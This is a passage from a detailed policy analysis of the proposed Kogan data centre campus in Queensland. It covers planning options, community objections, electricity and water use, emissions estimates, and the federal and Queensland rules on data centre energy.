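If the freeze simply runs out, the council could approve all or part of the campus, attach conditions or refuse it. Either side would then have a strong incentive to go to court. Gadens warns that the lack of rules written for data centres makes decisions about them more vulnerable to judicial review, because an objector can argue that the council applied the wrong criteria.

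A further direction would let Bleijie shape the result without taking over. He could order the council to decide by a certain date, as he did with the chief executive over Bungaban, or to attach particular conditions to any approval, perhaps on water use or power supply. He could also direct it to give all or part of the campus a preliminary approval, which accepts a development in principle but does not permit construction. The council could then approve in principle the first building, which Anthropic has reportedly agreed to rent, while the other three waited for the new rules.

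Section 95 does not let the minister order a refusal. To be sure the campus does not go ahead, Bleijie would have to call in the application and refuse it himself.

Of the four paths, a call-in best fits the government's stated plan to move such decisions to the state. It would also make Bleijie personally responsible for either rejecting an investment the premier had celebrated or approving one that nearly every submitter opposed or wanted to delay. New rules with a transitional clause would move the decision to state officials and require Zerra DC to negotiate with the community first. That may be more attractive politically, but the rules would have to take effect before the council decides. If they are not ready by 10 March, Bleijie will have to call in the application, issue another direction or let the council proceed under the current law.

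## The arguments for building, pausing and stopping

Residents who oppose the campus welcomed the freeze, as did the mayor, who had looked forward to the campus, and the two companies whose project the freeze delays, but they want different things from it. Anthropic and Zerra DC want permission to build. The community group Western Downs Says Pause wants laws in place first, while some farmers and climate campaigners object to the power and water the campus would use. Nearly everyone who wrote to the council objected or asked for a delay, but the submissions do not show what most residents think, or how many objectors would accept the campus on stricter terms.

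### The case for building

In a joint statement quoted by AAP, Anthropic and Zerra DC called the Western Downs one of the best places in Australia to build AI infrastructure and promised "skilled, long-term careers for the next generation close to home". That promise has appeal because many country towns lose school leavers to the cities, where there is more skilled work.

David Crisafulli has presented the campus mainly as a large private investment that he helped bring to Queensland. Andrew Smith, the mayor, was also enthusiastic at first. In September he told AAP that the permanent jobs would be "massive, for our region".

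The job numbers differ, however. Real Estate Source reports the forecasts in Zerra DC's application, which do not match the numbers Smith gave.

| | Zerra DC's application | Mayor Smith, September |
|---|---|---|
| Construction jobs | About 1,500 | More than 2,000 |
| Permanent jobs | About 1,400 | 1,000 or more |

The application's figures deserve more weight than Smith's, because he made clear that he was passing on the number of permanent jobs from others. But they are still a developer's forecast, and they describe the finished campus. If each of the four buildings employs the same number of people, the one Anthropic has reportedly agreed to rent would employ about 350 of the 1,400. Even 1,400 jobs is a small number for an investment of A$31.9 billion, at about A$23 million per job, because data centres need few staff once they are running.

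Zerra DC's economic assessment also estimates that the finished campus would add about A$760 million a year to the Queensland economy, including its effects on other businesses. That is about 0.15% of the state's annual output of roughly A$500 billion. The estimate counts profits as well as wages, and much of the profit would probably go to owners outside the region.

The location is the stronger part of the case for building. The site is in the Kogan East Special Industry Area, close to a cluster of power stations and high-voltage lines. "Special industry" is Queensland's planning term for activities that could seriously affect their neighbours, so the area suits a huge industrial building better than a suburb or ordinary farmland would. Zerra DC also points to its air cooling, which would keep water use low.

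The developer, Zerra DC, also presents the campus as good for the region's energy industry. Craze reports its view that the Western Downs is well placed to attract investment in renewable generation, battery storage and supporting infrastructure. The argument is that a large, steady customer makes new power plants easier to finance. This would be more persuasive if Zerra DC had committed to particular plants, and Howland notes that the company has not ruled out generating power from gas on the site.

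Some supporters of the industry think Australia already asks enough of developers. The Business Council, which represents large companies, warned in October against scaring off investment and, according to The Queenslander's *Don’t scare off data centre investment* (2026), argued that data centre developers already engage effectively with local communities. That is hard to reconcile with events at Kogan, where Zerra DC's own spokesperson told Reuters that the submissions "reinforce that people want a greater say in how the project develops".

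### What the community would receive

The benefits on offer are jobs, business for local suppliers and any gains from new energy investment. Press coverage mentions no community fund or regular payment from either Zerra DC or Anthropic. Zerra DC may offer more, since its spokesperson said it was expanding community engagement and planned to report the changes the public had demanded.

The developer of a large wind or solar farm in the same district would need a community benefit agreement with Western Downs Regional Council before applying for approval. The council signed its first such agreement on 24 April 2026, with the company behind the proposed Goombi Renewable Energy Hub, according to its *Western Downs Community Benefit Agreements set benchmark* (2026).

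The 2025 law that requires these agreements does not yet cover data centres. A solar farm supplying the campus might therefore need a formal agreement with the district, while the A$32 billion campus itself would not. Supporters of a pause can reasonably ask why the larger project should be exempt. Zerra DC could answer them by voluntarily negotiating an agreement, which would also prepare it for the community-support rules the state is drafting.

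### Different reasons for the same pause

Angela Prenzler of Western Downs Says Pause makes the most direct argument for waiting. She said in a statement that the campus would be one of the biggest industrial projects in Australia's history, but that there was "no current specific legislation at any level of government" to prevent or reduce its effects.

Prenzler is right that Queensland has no law specific to data centres, but it does have general laws on planning, water and the environment, and the council could attach conditions to an approval. She argues that general laws do not suit something this large. If the council approved the campus before the state wrote new rules, residents could live for decades beside a campus that did not meet them.

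Smith's reason is more about public confidence. On 1 December he said his community deserved to know that "the right questions have been asked" before anyone made a decision. He has not turned against the campus, and he was already somewhat cautious in September, when he said the council could not approve or refuse the application on the basis of job numbers. The freeze also appeals to him for a practical reason, because the state has more electricity and water specialists than a rural council does.

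Bleijie supports data centres if they meet the state's conditions. He said the government would welcome the investment and jobs "while also making sure they're not in people's backyards". He has also set tests on power prices, water and "data sovereignty", which usually means keeping data under the control of the country it comes from. A remote cattle property seems to meet the backyard test better than most sites, although people who farm nearby may disagree. Bleijie's other tests are harder to judge because he has not said how much lower power prices should be or how to measure a data centre's effect on them.

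Anthropic and Zerra DC welcomed the freeze too. Their support is weak evidence that the delay suits them, since they had little to gain from criticising a minister who might soon decide the application himself. But the freeze may also help them, because Zerra DC gets more time to respond to the submissions and a call-in would leave objectors little room to appeal.

These positions will probably diverge when the freeze ends. If Bleijie approved the campus in March with a few conditions on power and water, the companies would have what they wanted, and Smith might be satisfied if the state explained its reasoning. Western Downs Says Pause would have waited more than three months and still might not have the legislation it asked for.

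### The objections on water, power and climate

Liza Balmain, a farmer who speaks for the group Save our Darling Downs, told AAP in September that too much about the campus rested on assurances from the premier and the council. She wanted to know "exactly where the water is going to come from" and exactly how Zerra DC would power the site.

She said five good seasons had made people complacent about drought, and that they would have been readier to "put the brakes on" in 2019, during the drought that preceded the Black Summer bushfires. An El Niño, the Pacific climate pattern that often brings dry weather to eastern Australia, was developing as she spoke. The campus would operate through many droughts, so its water plan has to work in dry years. She also pointed out that a larger population would need water, which an estimate for the data centre alone would leave out.

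Balmain's published remarks do not call for the data centre to be refused, and a guaranteed water source and a firm power plan might resolve her concerns. Zerra DC has said it would rely first on rainwater and supplement it with recycled water and an existing dam. This partly addresses her concern about water, but rainwater is the source most exposed to the drought she describes.

The Climate Council, an Australian advocacy group, objects mainly to emissions. It said the campus would use three times as much power as Brisbane's 1.4 million residents and add 6.6 million tonnes of climate pollution a year. Its chief executive, Amanda McKenzie, compared this to putting more than two million cars on the road. A later Climate Council report ranked the campus as the most polluting data centre proposal in the country, according to Howland.

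The emissions estimate depends on the campus's final size and power source. It would be much lower if Zerra DC paid for enough new wind and solar farms to match the campus's electricity use, while gas generators on the site would support the Climate Council's case. The Council's objection would apply to any data centre of this size that relied on coal or gas, so moving the campus to another town would not address it.

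### Housing, farmland and noise

Better cooling or cleaner power cannot solve the housing problem. The planned workers' village would house up to 1,500 people, which is also the number of construction jobs in Zerra DC's application. This suggests the company expects to bring in most of the workforce, or at least wants to be able to house all of it without using local homes.

If that forecast is correct, the village would do much to protect local tenants. If Smith's figure of more than 2,000 is closer, at least 500 workers would need housing elsewhere, unless they already lived nearby. More jobs would strengthen both the case for the campus and the objection about housing.

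The village would close after construction, just as the campus began to need up to 1,400 permanent staff. If existing residents took most of those jobs, the extra demand for housing would be small. If the jobs went mainly to specialists from Brisbane or overseas, rents could rise while few local people got the promised careers. Training programmes or local hiring targets would help, but press coverage does not mention any firm commitment to either.

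The loss of farmland is a weaker objection to this site. Craze writes that "thousands of hectares" of grazing land would change use, but the same article gives the property's size as 725.5 hectares. The property already holds an intensive feedlot and lies in an industrial area. If the feedlot closed, its workers could lose their jobs and local grain growers could lose a customer. A fair count of the data centre's new jobs would subtract any lost at the feedlot. For most farmers, competition for water and electricity probably matters more than the loss of land.

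EconoTimes also lists construction noise and traffic among residents' concerns. Both should ease after four to six years of building, but the finished campus would also make some noise. Air cooling saves water but needs large banks of fans, which could make it louder for the nearest neighbours. The council could set noise limits as a condition, so noise is one of the easier objections to address.

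### Objections to data centres in general

Much of the Australian campaign against data centres began in cities and has little to do with Kogan. In September several councils asked a Senate inquiry for temporary bans on new development until national standards take effect. Information Age's *Councils push for data centre pause amid 'significant concerns'* (2026) reports that they included Lane Cove in Sydney, Wingecarribee in the New South Wales Southern Highlands, and, in Melbourne, Maribyrnong, Brimbank, Melton and Hume, where Zerra DC has its Campbellfield site.

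Lane Cove's complaint was partly about distance. Rochelle Flood, its deputy mayor, told the inquiry that the property company Goodman planned a data centre about 16 metres from the nearest home and 160 metres from a primary school. Goodman's manager remembered the distance to the home as 20 metres and agreed it was very close. Constantin reports that Goodman scrapped a A$1.2 billion Sydney data centre that month after fierce local opposition. It was probably the same project.

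Kogan is close to the kind of site people ask for when they object to data centres beside houses and schools. Flood told the senators that the planning system did not guarantee that the largest data centres were built away from homes and natural areas. Zerra DC could use that argument in its favour. But a national moratorium would stop the Queensland campus as well as the suburban ones, and some of the councils' other concerns, such as energy use and poor consultation, also apply at Kogan.

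The council in Toowoomba, the region east of the Western Downs, has taken a narrower approach. As enquiries from data centre companies increased, it moved to protect its drinking water without opposing the industry. w.media's *Queensland council moves to protect drinking water as data centre enquiries mount* presents the issue for Toowoomba as how data centres fit the resources of the places that host them. Councillor Rebecca Vonhoff said the response had been overwhelmingly positive, even from some large companies in the industry, which suggests a clear limit on water need not drive developers away. Vonhoff also favours leaving such decisions to councils because they are "the closest to the people", whereas the Queensland government plans the opposite.

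Few of the reported objections at Kogan concern AI itself. Zerra DC's representatives told the council that a significant number of submissions raised "reasonable matters" about water, power, noise, roads, housing and scale. A steelworks could attract most of the same complaints. But the list may understate hostility to AI, because people trying to influence a planning decision have good reason to focus on local effects such as water. EconoTimes also says that concern grew after Anthropic's name became public, although the news brought the campus much more attention and people may have been reacting to its size.

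### What the submissions and the petition can show

The council does not appear to have published a count of the submissions, and the two available counts differ. The better-sourced one comes from the filing made for Zerra DC, which Reuters reported on 20 November. It lists 598 submissions, of which two supported the campus, one was neutral and 595 opposed it or asked for a delay until the developer had met certain environmental requirements. Ten days later, Howland gave the numbers as 625 of 627, without naming a source.

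The second count has 29 more submissions than the first but 30 more objections or requests for delay, so at least one submission must have changed category or dropped out. The extra submissions may have arrived late or lacked a required detail. The difference hardly matters, since the share objecting or seeking delay is 99.5% in one count and 99.7% in the other. The 595 figure is preferable because its origin is known and Zerra DC had no reason to exaggerate the opposition.

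Each submission took some effort. Western Downs Regional Council's *Making a Public Submission for a Planning Application* says that a "properly made" submission must arrive on time, give each author's name and residential address, and state the facts and circumstances behind its grounds. Several hundred people doing this is serious opposition for a rural district. Anyone could also write in favour, but only two did, even though the campus promised work for local firms and the mayor had praised it.

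The submissions still don't measure local opinion as a poll would. The people who write are those who care most, and opponents have an extra incentive because a submission can give them a right of appeal. The Western Downs has about 35,000 residents, so even if every submission came from a different local person, fewer than 2% of residents took part. Reuters described the opposition as coming from residents, but Western Downs Regional Council accepts submissions from anyone. The council could use submitters' addresses to publish a breakdown of local and outside submissions, which would help show how much of the opposition is local.

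Both counts combine opposition with requests for delay, which is the larger gap in the evidence. The 595 would include both someone who never wants a data centre at Kogan and someone who wants a better water study first. Zerra DC could win over many people with stronger evidence and binding promises if most of the 595 want a delay, but more consultation would change little if most oppose the project outright.

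AAP reports that the petition had gathered almost 25,000 signatures since August, far more than the number of submissions, and describes it as opposing the data centre rather than asking for a delay. That total is equal to about 70% of the council area's population, including children, so many of the signatures almost certainly came from elsewhere. Signing also takes much less thought than writing a submission. The petition is good evidence that the campus has become a political issue beyond the Western Downs, which matters to a state government, but it is weaker evidence of what people in Dalby or Kogan want.

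Neither total determines the outcome of the application. The council asks for the reasons behind each submission, and one well-supported objection about water could count for more than hundreds of signatures.

### Where the sides really part

The disagreement over power and water is partly about facts. Zerra DC says the campus would use little water and bring energy investment to the region, while opponents doubt the water supply and expect heavy demand on the grid. Better studies and conditions that made the company's promises enforceable could narrow the disagreement. But people who do not trust the developer or the government will want to know who would check the results, and what would happen if a running data centre broke its limits.

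Whether rules must come first depends less on evidence. The companies have accepted a delay, but they have not publicly agreed to meet rules that do not exist yet. Prenzler's group believes a delay that ended without such rules would not serve its purpose. Bleijie has to choose between these positions when he decides whether the state's new framework should cover an application Zerra DC lodged in August.

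The sides also disagree about who would be harmed by a delay or a hasty approval. Delay would hurt Zerra DC and Anthropic first, and the region could lose jobs if they invested elsewhere. A hasty approval would put more of the risk on farmers, tenants and other electricity users, who would have no share in the profits. A mistaken approval would also be harder to correct than a mistaken refusal, because Zerra DC could apply again but no council could easily remove a finished campus.

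## Electricity and water: what the campus would use and who would pay

At full use, the four buildings would consume about 28% as much electricity as all of Queensland does now. They would need little water once open, but much more during construction. Zerra DC has promised to pay for its own grid connection, but no published agreement makes the promise binding. The connection is probably the cheaper part of the grid costs. Whether Zerra DC must also pay for new wind and solar farms depends on a dispute between the federal and Queensland governments.

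### How much electricity the campus would use

MacroBusiness estimates that the campus would use up to 47 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a day, an average draw of 1.96 GW. That is 27.6% of the roughly 170 GWh that Queensland uses daily, slightly more than the "quarter" in the article's headline. The article also compares the campus's use to that of 1.5 million households, which looks too low because it implies 31 kilowatt-hours a day per home. The average Australian home uses fewer than 20, so 2.5 million households is closer.

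The 47 GWh figure is closer to a maximum than a forecast. The campus would use that much only if all 1.44 GW of servers ran at full power day and night, and cooling and other equipment drew another 36%. Data centres rarely run like that, because demand for inference rises and falls with users' working hours, operators keep spare servers, and cooling takes much less power on a winter night than on a summer afternoon.

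Other analysts say the campus could take up to a fifth of the state's grid, according to Hannam (2026), in *Bowen test*. Their method is unclear, but at least three calculations give roughly that answer:

- The servers alone, running constantly, would use 34.6 GWh a day, or 20% of 170.
- If the campus's 47 GWh is added to the state total, its share of the new total is 22%.
- The four buildings' peak demand of 2.16 GW is about a fifth of Queensland's record peak of around 11 GW.

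"A fifth" and "28%" can therefore describe the same campus. The number of buildings matters more than which of the two figures is used. In the table, "heavy use" means about 91% of peak demand, the rate underlying the 47 GWh estimate, and "moderate use" means 65%, an illustrative figure.

| | Heavy use | Moderate use |
|---|---|---|
| One building | 11.8 GWh a day (7% of state use) | 8.4 GWh (5%) |
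| Two buildings | 23.5 GWh (14%) | 16.8 GWh (10%) |
| Four buildings | 47 GWh (28%) | 33.7 GWh (20%) |

The building Anthropic has reportedly agreed to rent would use 5% to 7% as much electricity as Queensland does today. The aluminium smelter at Boyne Island, usually described as the state's largest electricity user, draws a little under 1 GW. Anthropic's building would draw about half as much, and the full campus about twice as much.

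There is reason to doubt that all four buildings will go ahead. *Getting the balance right*, a report from the CEFC, the federal government's clean energy bank, forecasts that Australia will have 2.2 to 3.2 GW of operating data centre capacity by 2035. Kogan's 1.44 GW would be 45% to 65% of that, so either the forecast is too low or developers will drop many of their proposals. Infrastructure NSW's *NSW data centre guidelines* cites an estimate by the consultancy Oxford Economics that six in every seven megawatts of data centre connection requests are speculative, or "phantom", demand. The first building at Kogan is more likely to go ahead than the average proposal because it has a tenant, but the other three have no announced tenants.

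### How the campus could get its power

Zerra DC plans to connect to the high-voltage network at Braemar. W.Media reports that the campus would have its own switching stations at 275 and 330 kilovolts and would distribute power to the buildings at 33 kilovolts. The application describes a phased plan to use both nearby generation and capacity on the transmission network.

Connecting the campus to the grid does not add to the electricity supply. If the campus takes 2 GW from existing power stations, other customers need 2 GW from somewhere else, unless the stations have that much to spare at the time.

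A power purchase agreement is one way to add supply. The buyer promises to buy electricity from a particular wind or solar farm for perhaps ten or fifteen years, which helps the farm's owner borrow the money to build it. Alison Reeve of the Grattan Institute, a public policy think tank, writes that existing data centres get about 70% of their electricity from renewables through such agreements because it keeps their costs down.

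At heavy use, the first building would need 4.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. A wind farm typically produces about 35% of its maximum over a year, so matching that use would take about 1.4 GW of wind, or 200 turbines of 7 MW each. That is roughly another wind farm the size of Bungaban, which the state approved last year with up to 204 turbines. All four buildings would need about four wind farms of that size. Solar farms produce a smaller share of their maximum, so the first building alone would need about 2 GW of solar panels.

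Batteries can shift some of that energy to another part of the day. AltEnergy's *Three data centre projects in three states, with three differing power plans* (2026) mentions an 800 megawatt-hour battery in South Australia that a rival developer, Firmus, is supporting. A battery that size could power the full campus for only about 25 minutes, or the first building for just over an hour and a half. The batteries in Zerra DC's plans are meant to carry the site through brief interruptions, not to supply it overnight.

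Gas is the other possibility, since Howland reports that Zerra DC has not ruled out a gas plant on the site. Gas generators can run at any hour, and with a plant on site the campus would need less from the transmission network. Braemar already has gas-fired stations, so fuel is probably available. But Reeve describes gas as the most expensive form of generation, and developers wait years for new turbines. A gas plant would probably need further planning approval. The application covers the data centre, workers' housing and a concrete batching plant, but W.Media's account of it does not mention a power station.

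Anthropic would probably pay for the electricity it used, whatever the source, because data centre tenants usually pay for power on top of their rent. At an illustrative price of A$90 per megawatt-hour, the first building's power would cost about A$390 million a year.

### Renewable contracts and the evening peak

A company can buy as much renewable electricity as it uses over a year and still rely on coal every night. Suppose Anthropic's building draws a steady 490 MW and Zerra DC contracts 2 GW of solar to match it:

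1. At midday the solar farm produces up to four times what the building needs, and the surplus goes to other customers.
2. At 7 pm it produces nothing, and the building takes all 490 MW from the grid, where much of the power at that hour comes from coal and gas.
3. Over the year the two amounts are equal, so the company can describe the building as 100% renewable.

If solar power meets the building's needs for ten hours a day, the grid has to supply the other fourteen, or nearly 60% of the building's electricity. Storing that much solar power each day would take about 6.9 GWh of batteries, or nearly nine batteries like the South Australian one. A mix of wind and solar needs less storage because wind often blows at night, though some weeks have little of either.

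Yearly matching can still cut emissions even if it does not make the building's evening supply clean, because the midday surplus can replace coal power that someone else would have used. The benefit shrinks as more solar farms are built, because Queensland already has plenty of cheap solar power at noon.

The timing of electricity use also affects reliability and price. PV Tech's *Australia’s data centre energy rules take shape* notes that a data centre with solar certificates can still draw heavily from the grid in the evening, when supply is tightest. Certificates are tradeable records that a renewable generator has produced a certain amount of electricity. The Clean Energy Council, an industry group, wants data centres to be able to use them temporarily while they invest in new supply, according to Argus Media's *Australian data centre green push on despite opposition* (2026). The Climate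 Council objects that buying certificates does not ensure that anyone builds enough new capacity. For example, a ten-year-old solar farm would be running whether or not a data centre bought its certificates.

Companies usually deal with the timing problem through "firming", which means arranging supply from batteries, hydroelectric storage or gas for when wind and solar are not available. A power contract for Kogan would need to specify whether the wind and solar farms are new and what supplies the campus when they stop generating, because the term "100% renewable" covers neither.

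### Who would pay for the grid

Zerra DC, the developer, promised to pay for the grid connection. AltEnergy quotes its plans to fund the dedicated infrastructure linking the campus to Braemar, and two unnamed sources told Reuters in September that it would do so. Some reports attribute the promise to Anthropic, but Anthropic has made no public pledge about grid costs at Kogan.

The promise is worth less than it may seem, because a large customer normally pays for equipment that only it uses, and Braemar is just 600 metres from the site. The larger cost may be in the shared network, such as a new transmission line that helps supply the campus but also serves other customers. Under current rules, network companies can recover much of that cost from everyone's bills.

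The federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, has started a process to change this. According to MinterEllison's *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery*, the aim is for data centres and other large users to underwrite the cost of network infrastructure so that other consumers do not pay it. New South Wales introduced a bill for the same purpose in August. Until such a rule covers Queensland, other customers could still pay part of the cost even if Zerra DC keeps its promise in full.

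No published agreement makes the promise binding. A connection contract with Powerlink, the state-owned company that runs Queensland's transmission network, could do so, as could a condition of planning approval. The public could check a planning condition more easily because connection contracts are usually confidential.

Zerra DC's wording on new generation is looser. The company says it intends to avoid "adverse impacts on consumer power prices", partly by supporting new renewable and firming capacity "as the project grows". AltEnergy concludes that the campus would at first draw on the grid without supporting any new renewable supply. If so, the first building, the one linked to Anthropic, would be the one operating during that period.

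Households could also pay through the wholesale price, which is what retailers pay generators for power. If demand grows and supply doesn't, expensive generators run more often, and when they run, they set the price for the whole market. The Climate Council's *Queensland Government would raise power prices and pollution with data centre gamble* estimates that data centre growth without renewable requirements would raise Queensland's wholesale price by 14% by 2035. Wholesale power makes up roughly a third of a household bill, so bills would rise by about 5%. The estimate covers data centres in general and may not have included this campus at full size, because it was published in June, two months before Zerra DC lodged its application.

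### What the emissions estimates assume

The Climate Council's September estimate of 6.6 million tonnes of emissions a year is not extreme for a campus without its own renewable supply. The four buildings would use 47 GWh a day, or 17.2 TWh a year, so the estimate implies 0.38 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Queensland's grid now emits nearly twice that on average, which would put the campus's emissions at about 12 million tonnes a year. The Climate Council must have assumed lower electricity use, a cleaner future grid or both.

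The later study, by the Climate Council and the Carbon Zero Initiative, ranked the campus as the most polluting data centre proposal in Australia, but it uses harsher assumptions. It assumes that developers build all nine data centres in its totals and do not match their demand with renewable energy or storage. The Queenslander's *Dirty data* (2026) reports that the nine could together emit 40 million tonnes a year by 2035 and use more than 50 TWh of electricity. That is close to 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, almost as much as a black coal power station emits.

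On those assumptions, the ranking mostly reflects the campus's size and location, because a very large data centre on a coal-heavy grid will rank at or near the top of any list of yearly emissions. The ranking does not show that Zerra DC's buildings would be less efficient than others, or what they would emit if the company contracted new wind farms and firming. It is more useful as an estimate of how much the choice of power source could affect emissions.

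Using on-site gas would not change emissions much. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour and a less efficient one 0.5 or more, so running all four buildings on gas would emit roughly 7 to 9 million tonnes a year. That is less than at today's grid average but slightly more than the Climate Council's September estimate. Emissions from on-site gas would also be harder to reduce later, because the grid should get cleaner as coal stations close, while a new gas plant can run for decades.

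Zerra DC does not appear to have replied publicly to the ranking, but it has promised to support new renewables as the campus grows. Belinda Dennett of the industry group Data Centres Australia said a similar report "mischaracterises both the scale and the causal relationship" between data centres and emissions, according to Information Age's *Energy vampires*. She argued that electric cars, household electrification and manufacturing also add to demand, and that data centres use less energy than servers in office basements.

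Any new demand on a coal-heavy grid adds emissions. Electric cars offset some of theirs by replacing petrol, but the realistic alternative to the Kogan campus is a data centre somewhere else. The campus's net effect on emissions therefore depends partly on how clean the grid there is.

### Air cooling and the water supply

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to move outdoors. Many data centres do this by evaporating water, which is cheap and effective but often takes one to two litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 1.44 GW of servers would use 35 to 69 million litres a day, more than the Kogan site could plausibly supply.

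Zerra DC plans to cool the servers with closed loops and air. Water or another liquid circulates through sealed pipes, carrying heat from the servers to outdoor units, where fans blow air across the pipes. The same liquid then recirculates, so the system loses very little of it.

But air cooling uses more electricity. Evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, which fans alone cannot do. On a hot day, an air-cooled site may therefore have to run chillers, which work like large refrigerators. Summer afternoons around Dalby often pass 30°C, and homes also use a lot of air conditioning at those times. The need to power chillers may be one reason the first substation has so much more capacity than the servers require.

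The saving in water is also smaller if the extra electricity comes from a power station that evaporates water. A coal station with cooling towers uses around 1.5 to 2 litres per kilowatt-hour. If such stations supplied only a tenth of the 47 GWh the campus would use each day, they would evaporate about 8 million litres a day, over a hundred times what the data centre would use on site. The nearby Kogan Creek station needs far less because it uses air cooling, and wind and solar farms need almost none.

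According to the planning documents, each building would use 16.5 kilolitres (kL, or thousands of litres) of water a day once operating. Craze gives that figure as if it covered the whole campus. Four buildings would use 66 kL a day, about as much as 130 homes. The totals below are in megalitres (ML), or millions of litres.

| | One building | Four buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Daily operation | 16.5 kL | 66 kL |
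| A year of operation | 4.8 to 6 ML | 19 to 24 ML |
| First flushing and filling of the cooling loops | 26.9 ML | 108 ML |

The yearly figure is a range because the documents give 4.8 ML per building, but 16.5 kL every day for a year comes to 6 ML. The lower figure fits if staff use drinking water on only about 250 working days a year. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

Water use would peak during construction. W.Media reports a peak demand of 322 kL a day, plus up to 200 kL a day for dust suppression and other building work. The combined 522 kL is eight times what the finished campus would use each day with all four buildings running, and a full year at that rate would take 190 ML. The 322 kL works out to 215 litres for each of the 1,500 people in the workers' village, roughly what a person uses at home, so the village probably accounts for most of it.

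The nearest town water pipe is about 15 km away, so Zerra DC plans to rely mainly on rainwater once the campus is open. That is plausible in an ordinary year. If each building had 18,000 square metres of roof, 600 mm of rain would yield roughly 8.6 ML after losses, more than the 6 ML each building needs. With half the rain, each building would collect 4.3 ML and need dam or recycled water for the rest.

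Rainwater cannot supply the construction work, because the roofs that would collect it will not exist yet. It also cannot quickly supply the first 26.9 ML for the cooling loops, which is three years of rain from one roof. Zerra DC will therefore find it harder to answer Liza Balmain's question about the source of the water for the construction years than for the decades after them. About 20 large tanker loads could deliver 522 kL a day, but that would only move the demand to another town's supply.

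Replacing the feedlot could make a large difference to water use on the property. Feedlot cattle drink about 45 litres a day each, so 24,000 of them would need just over 1,000 kL a day, roughly twice the construction peak. If the campus replaces the feedlot, water use could fall from the first day, provided the same dam or bores can supply the builders. If the feedlot stays, all of the campus's water use is additional.

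The low figure for water use during operation also depends on the cooling design not changing. An operator might later want to add evaporative cooling to save electricity or support more powerful chips. The council or the minister could prevent that by requiring air cooling or a yearly limit on water use as a condition of approval.

### What Canberra and Queensland would each require

The federal government wants national standards for large data centres. Its July plan would require them to pay their full share of grid connection costs and act as "net generators rather than net users of energy", according to Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*. They would also have to minimise water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure. The campus already seems close to meeting the water requirements.

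Energy ministers agreed on 28 July to prepare rules that would make data centres match their demand with additional renewable generation, although Queensland and the Northern Territory objected. PV Tech's *Queensland and the Northern Territory break ranks* reports that the new generation would have to be in the same state as the data centre. For example, Zerra DC could not meet the rule with a wind farm in Victoria.

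The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules of the national electricity market, has advised ministers on how to do this. Its advice covers the timing problem as well as the yearly total. Energy-Storage.news' *Australia advances data centre energy policy on three fronts* describes recommendations that data centres contract for firming capacity and that those above a certain size register as market participants. Registration would let the grid operator see how much power they draw and enforce the firming requirement. The AEMC also wants data centres to use less power when supply is tight.

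David Janetzki, Queensland's treasurer and energy minister, said a 100% requirement "precludes more commercial outcome possibilities", according to Renew Economy. He supports wind and solar where they make commercial sense but wants gas to be able to compete. His government owns several coal and gas power stations, so it would gain from selling their output to data centres. In August Crisafulli vowed to fight the federal plan, according to The New Daily's *State to defy federal govt on rules for data centres* (2026).

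National Cabinet then endorsed mandatory standards on 26 August without naming a source of electricity. Dale Last, a Queensland minister, presented this as a win that let data centres use existing power sources, according to 4BC's *QLD secures energy win for data centers despite Canberra pushback* (2026). Bowen said two days later that the law would still require 100% renewables with firming, which could be gas. The Queenslander's *Environment ministers meet to thrash out standards* (2026) reports that a state could get an exception only if it first proved it had a cheaper source. Hannam's *Queensland insists it will power data centres with coal and gas* (2026) reported that Crisafulli was still "firm" on coal and gas in late September.

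For the campus, the versions differ as follows.

| Version | New renewable supply | Role of coal and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Federal "net generator" plan | More than the campus uses, so over 17.2 TWh a year for four buildings at heavy use | Gas as backup |
| Energy ministers' July agreement | As much as the campus uses, built in Queensland | Gas as backup |
| Bowen's possible exception | Less, if Queensland proves that its own generation is cheaper | Part of the main supply |
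| Queensland's position | None required | Main supply, if the price is right |

Queensland's concern about speed is reasonable. Four wind farms the size of Bungaban would take years to approve and build, and the state's planning minister has shown he will refuse a wind farm. A strict rule that supply must come first could delay the later buildings or lead Zerra DC to build fewer of them.

The cost argument for coal and gas is weaker. Reeve writes that new coal costs more than new renewables, and that solar undercuts even existing coal for much of the day. Old coal stations can still supply cheap power at night, but their output is limited, and a data centre that buys it leaves other customers to find power elsewhere. Electricity is about 10% of a data centre's total spending, so paying a fifth more for power would raise the total by about 2%. *Cost to data centres of BYO renewables is "negligible"*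 (Hannam, 2026) cites two reports published in December, which found that the renewables requirement would add little to developers' costs, while households would pay A$3 billion more without it. That is about A$300 a household if the cost is spread evenly across the country.

Federal rules would probably apply to the campus even though Zerra DC lodged its planning application in August. The rules would cover large electricity users rather than planning applications, and the first building could not open before 2027. With 360 MW of servers, it would exceed any likely size threshold; the Climate Council and the Carbon Zero Initiative suggested 30 MW.

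It is less certain that Canberra can enforce its version in Queensland. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules* that legislating despite the state's refusal raises constitutional questions. The federal parliament has no general power over electricity or land use, but it can regulate companies, including Zerra DC's project company. Another route is to change the electricity market's rules. Hannam (2026) reports in *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off* that one proposal from Bowen could force data centres without enough firm power to switch off when the grid is under strain. Anthropic would then have to use backup generators or send users' requests to servers elsewhere.

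The federal government expected to release draft legislation before the end of 2026. Until it does, Zerra DC cannot know how much new generation it must pay for, and Bleijie has to judge the campus's effect on power prices without knowing where its power will come from. He could remove some of this uncertainty by making new supply a condition of approval, but his premier has spent months arguing against such a requirement.

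## How the campus fits Anthropic's computing expansion

The first building at Kogan would supply roughly 2% to 4% of the computing capacity that Anthropic has arranged worldwide. The lease fits a newer strategy of renting whole data centres, which makes Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it. Anthropic has not explained why it chose this site, but the most likely reasons are the nearby power and a state government keen to host it. The lease also drew criticism because Anthropic signed it days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down.

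### Four ways to get computing

Anthropic owns little of the equipment it uses. It spent US$482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed US$321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

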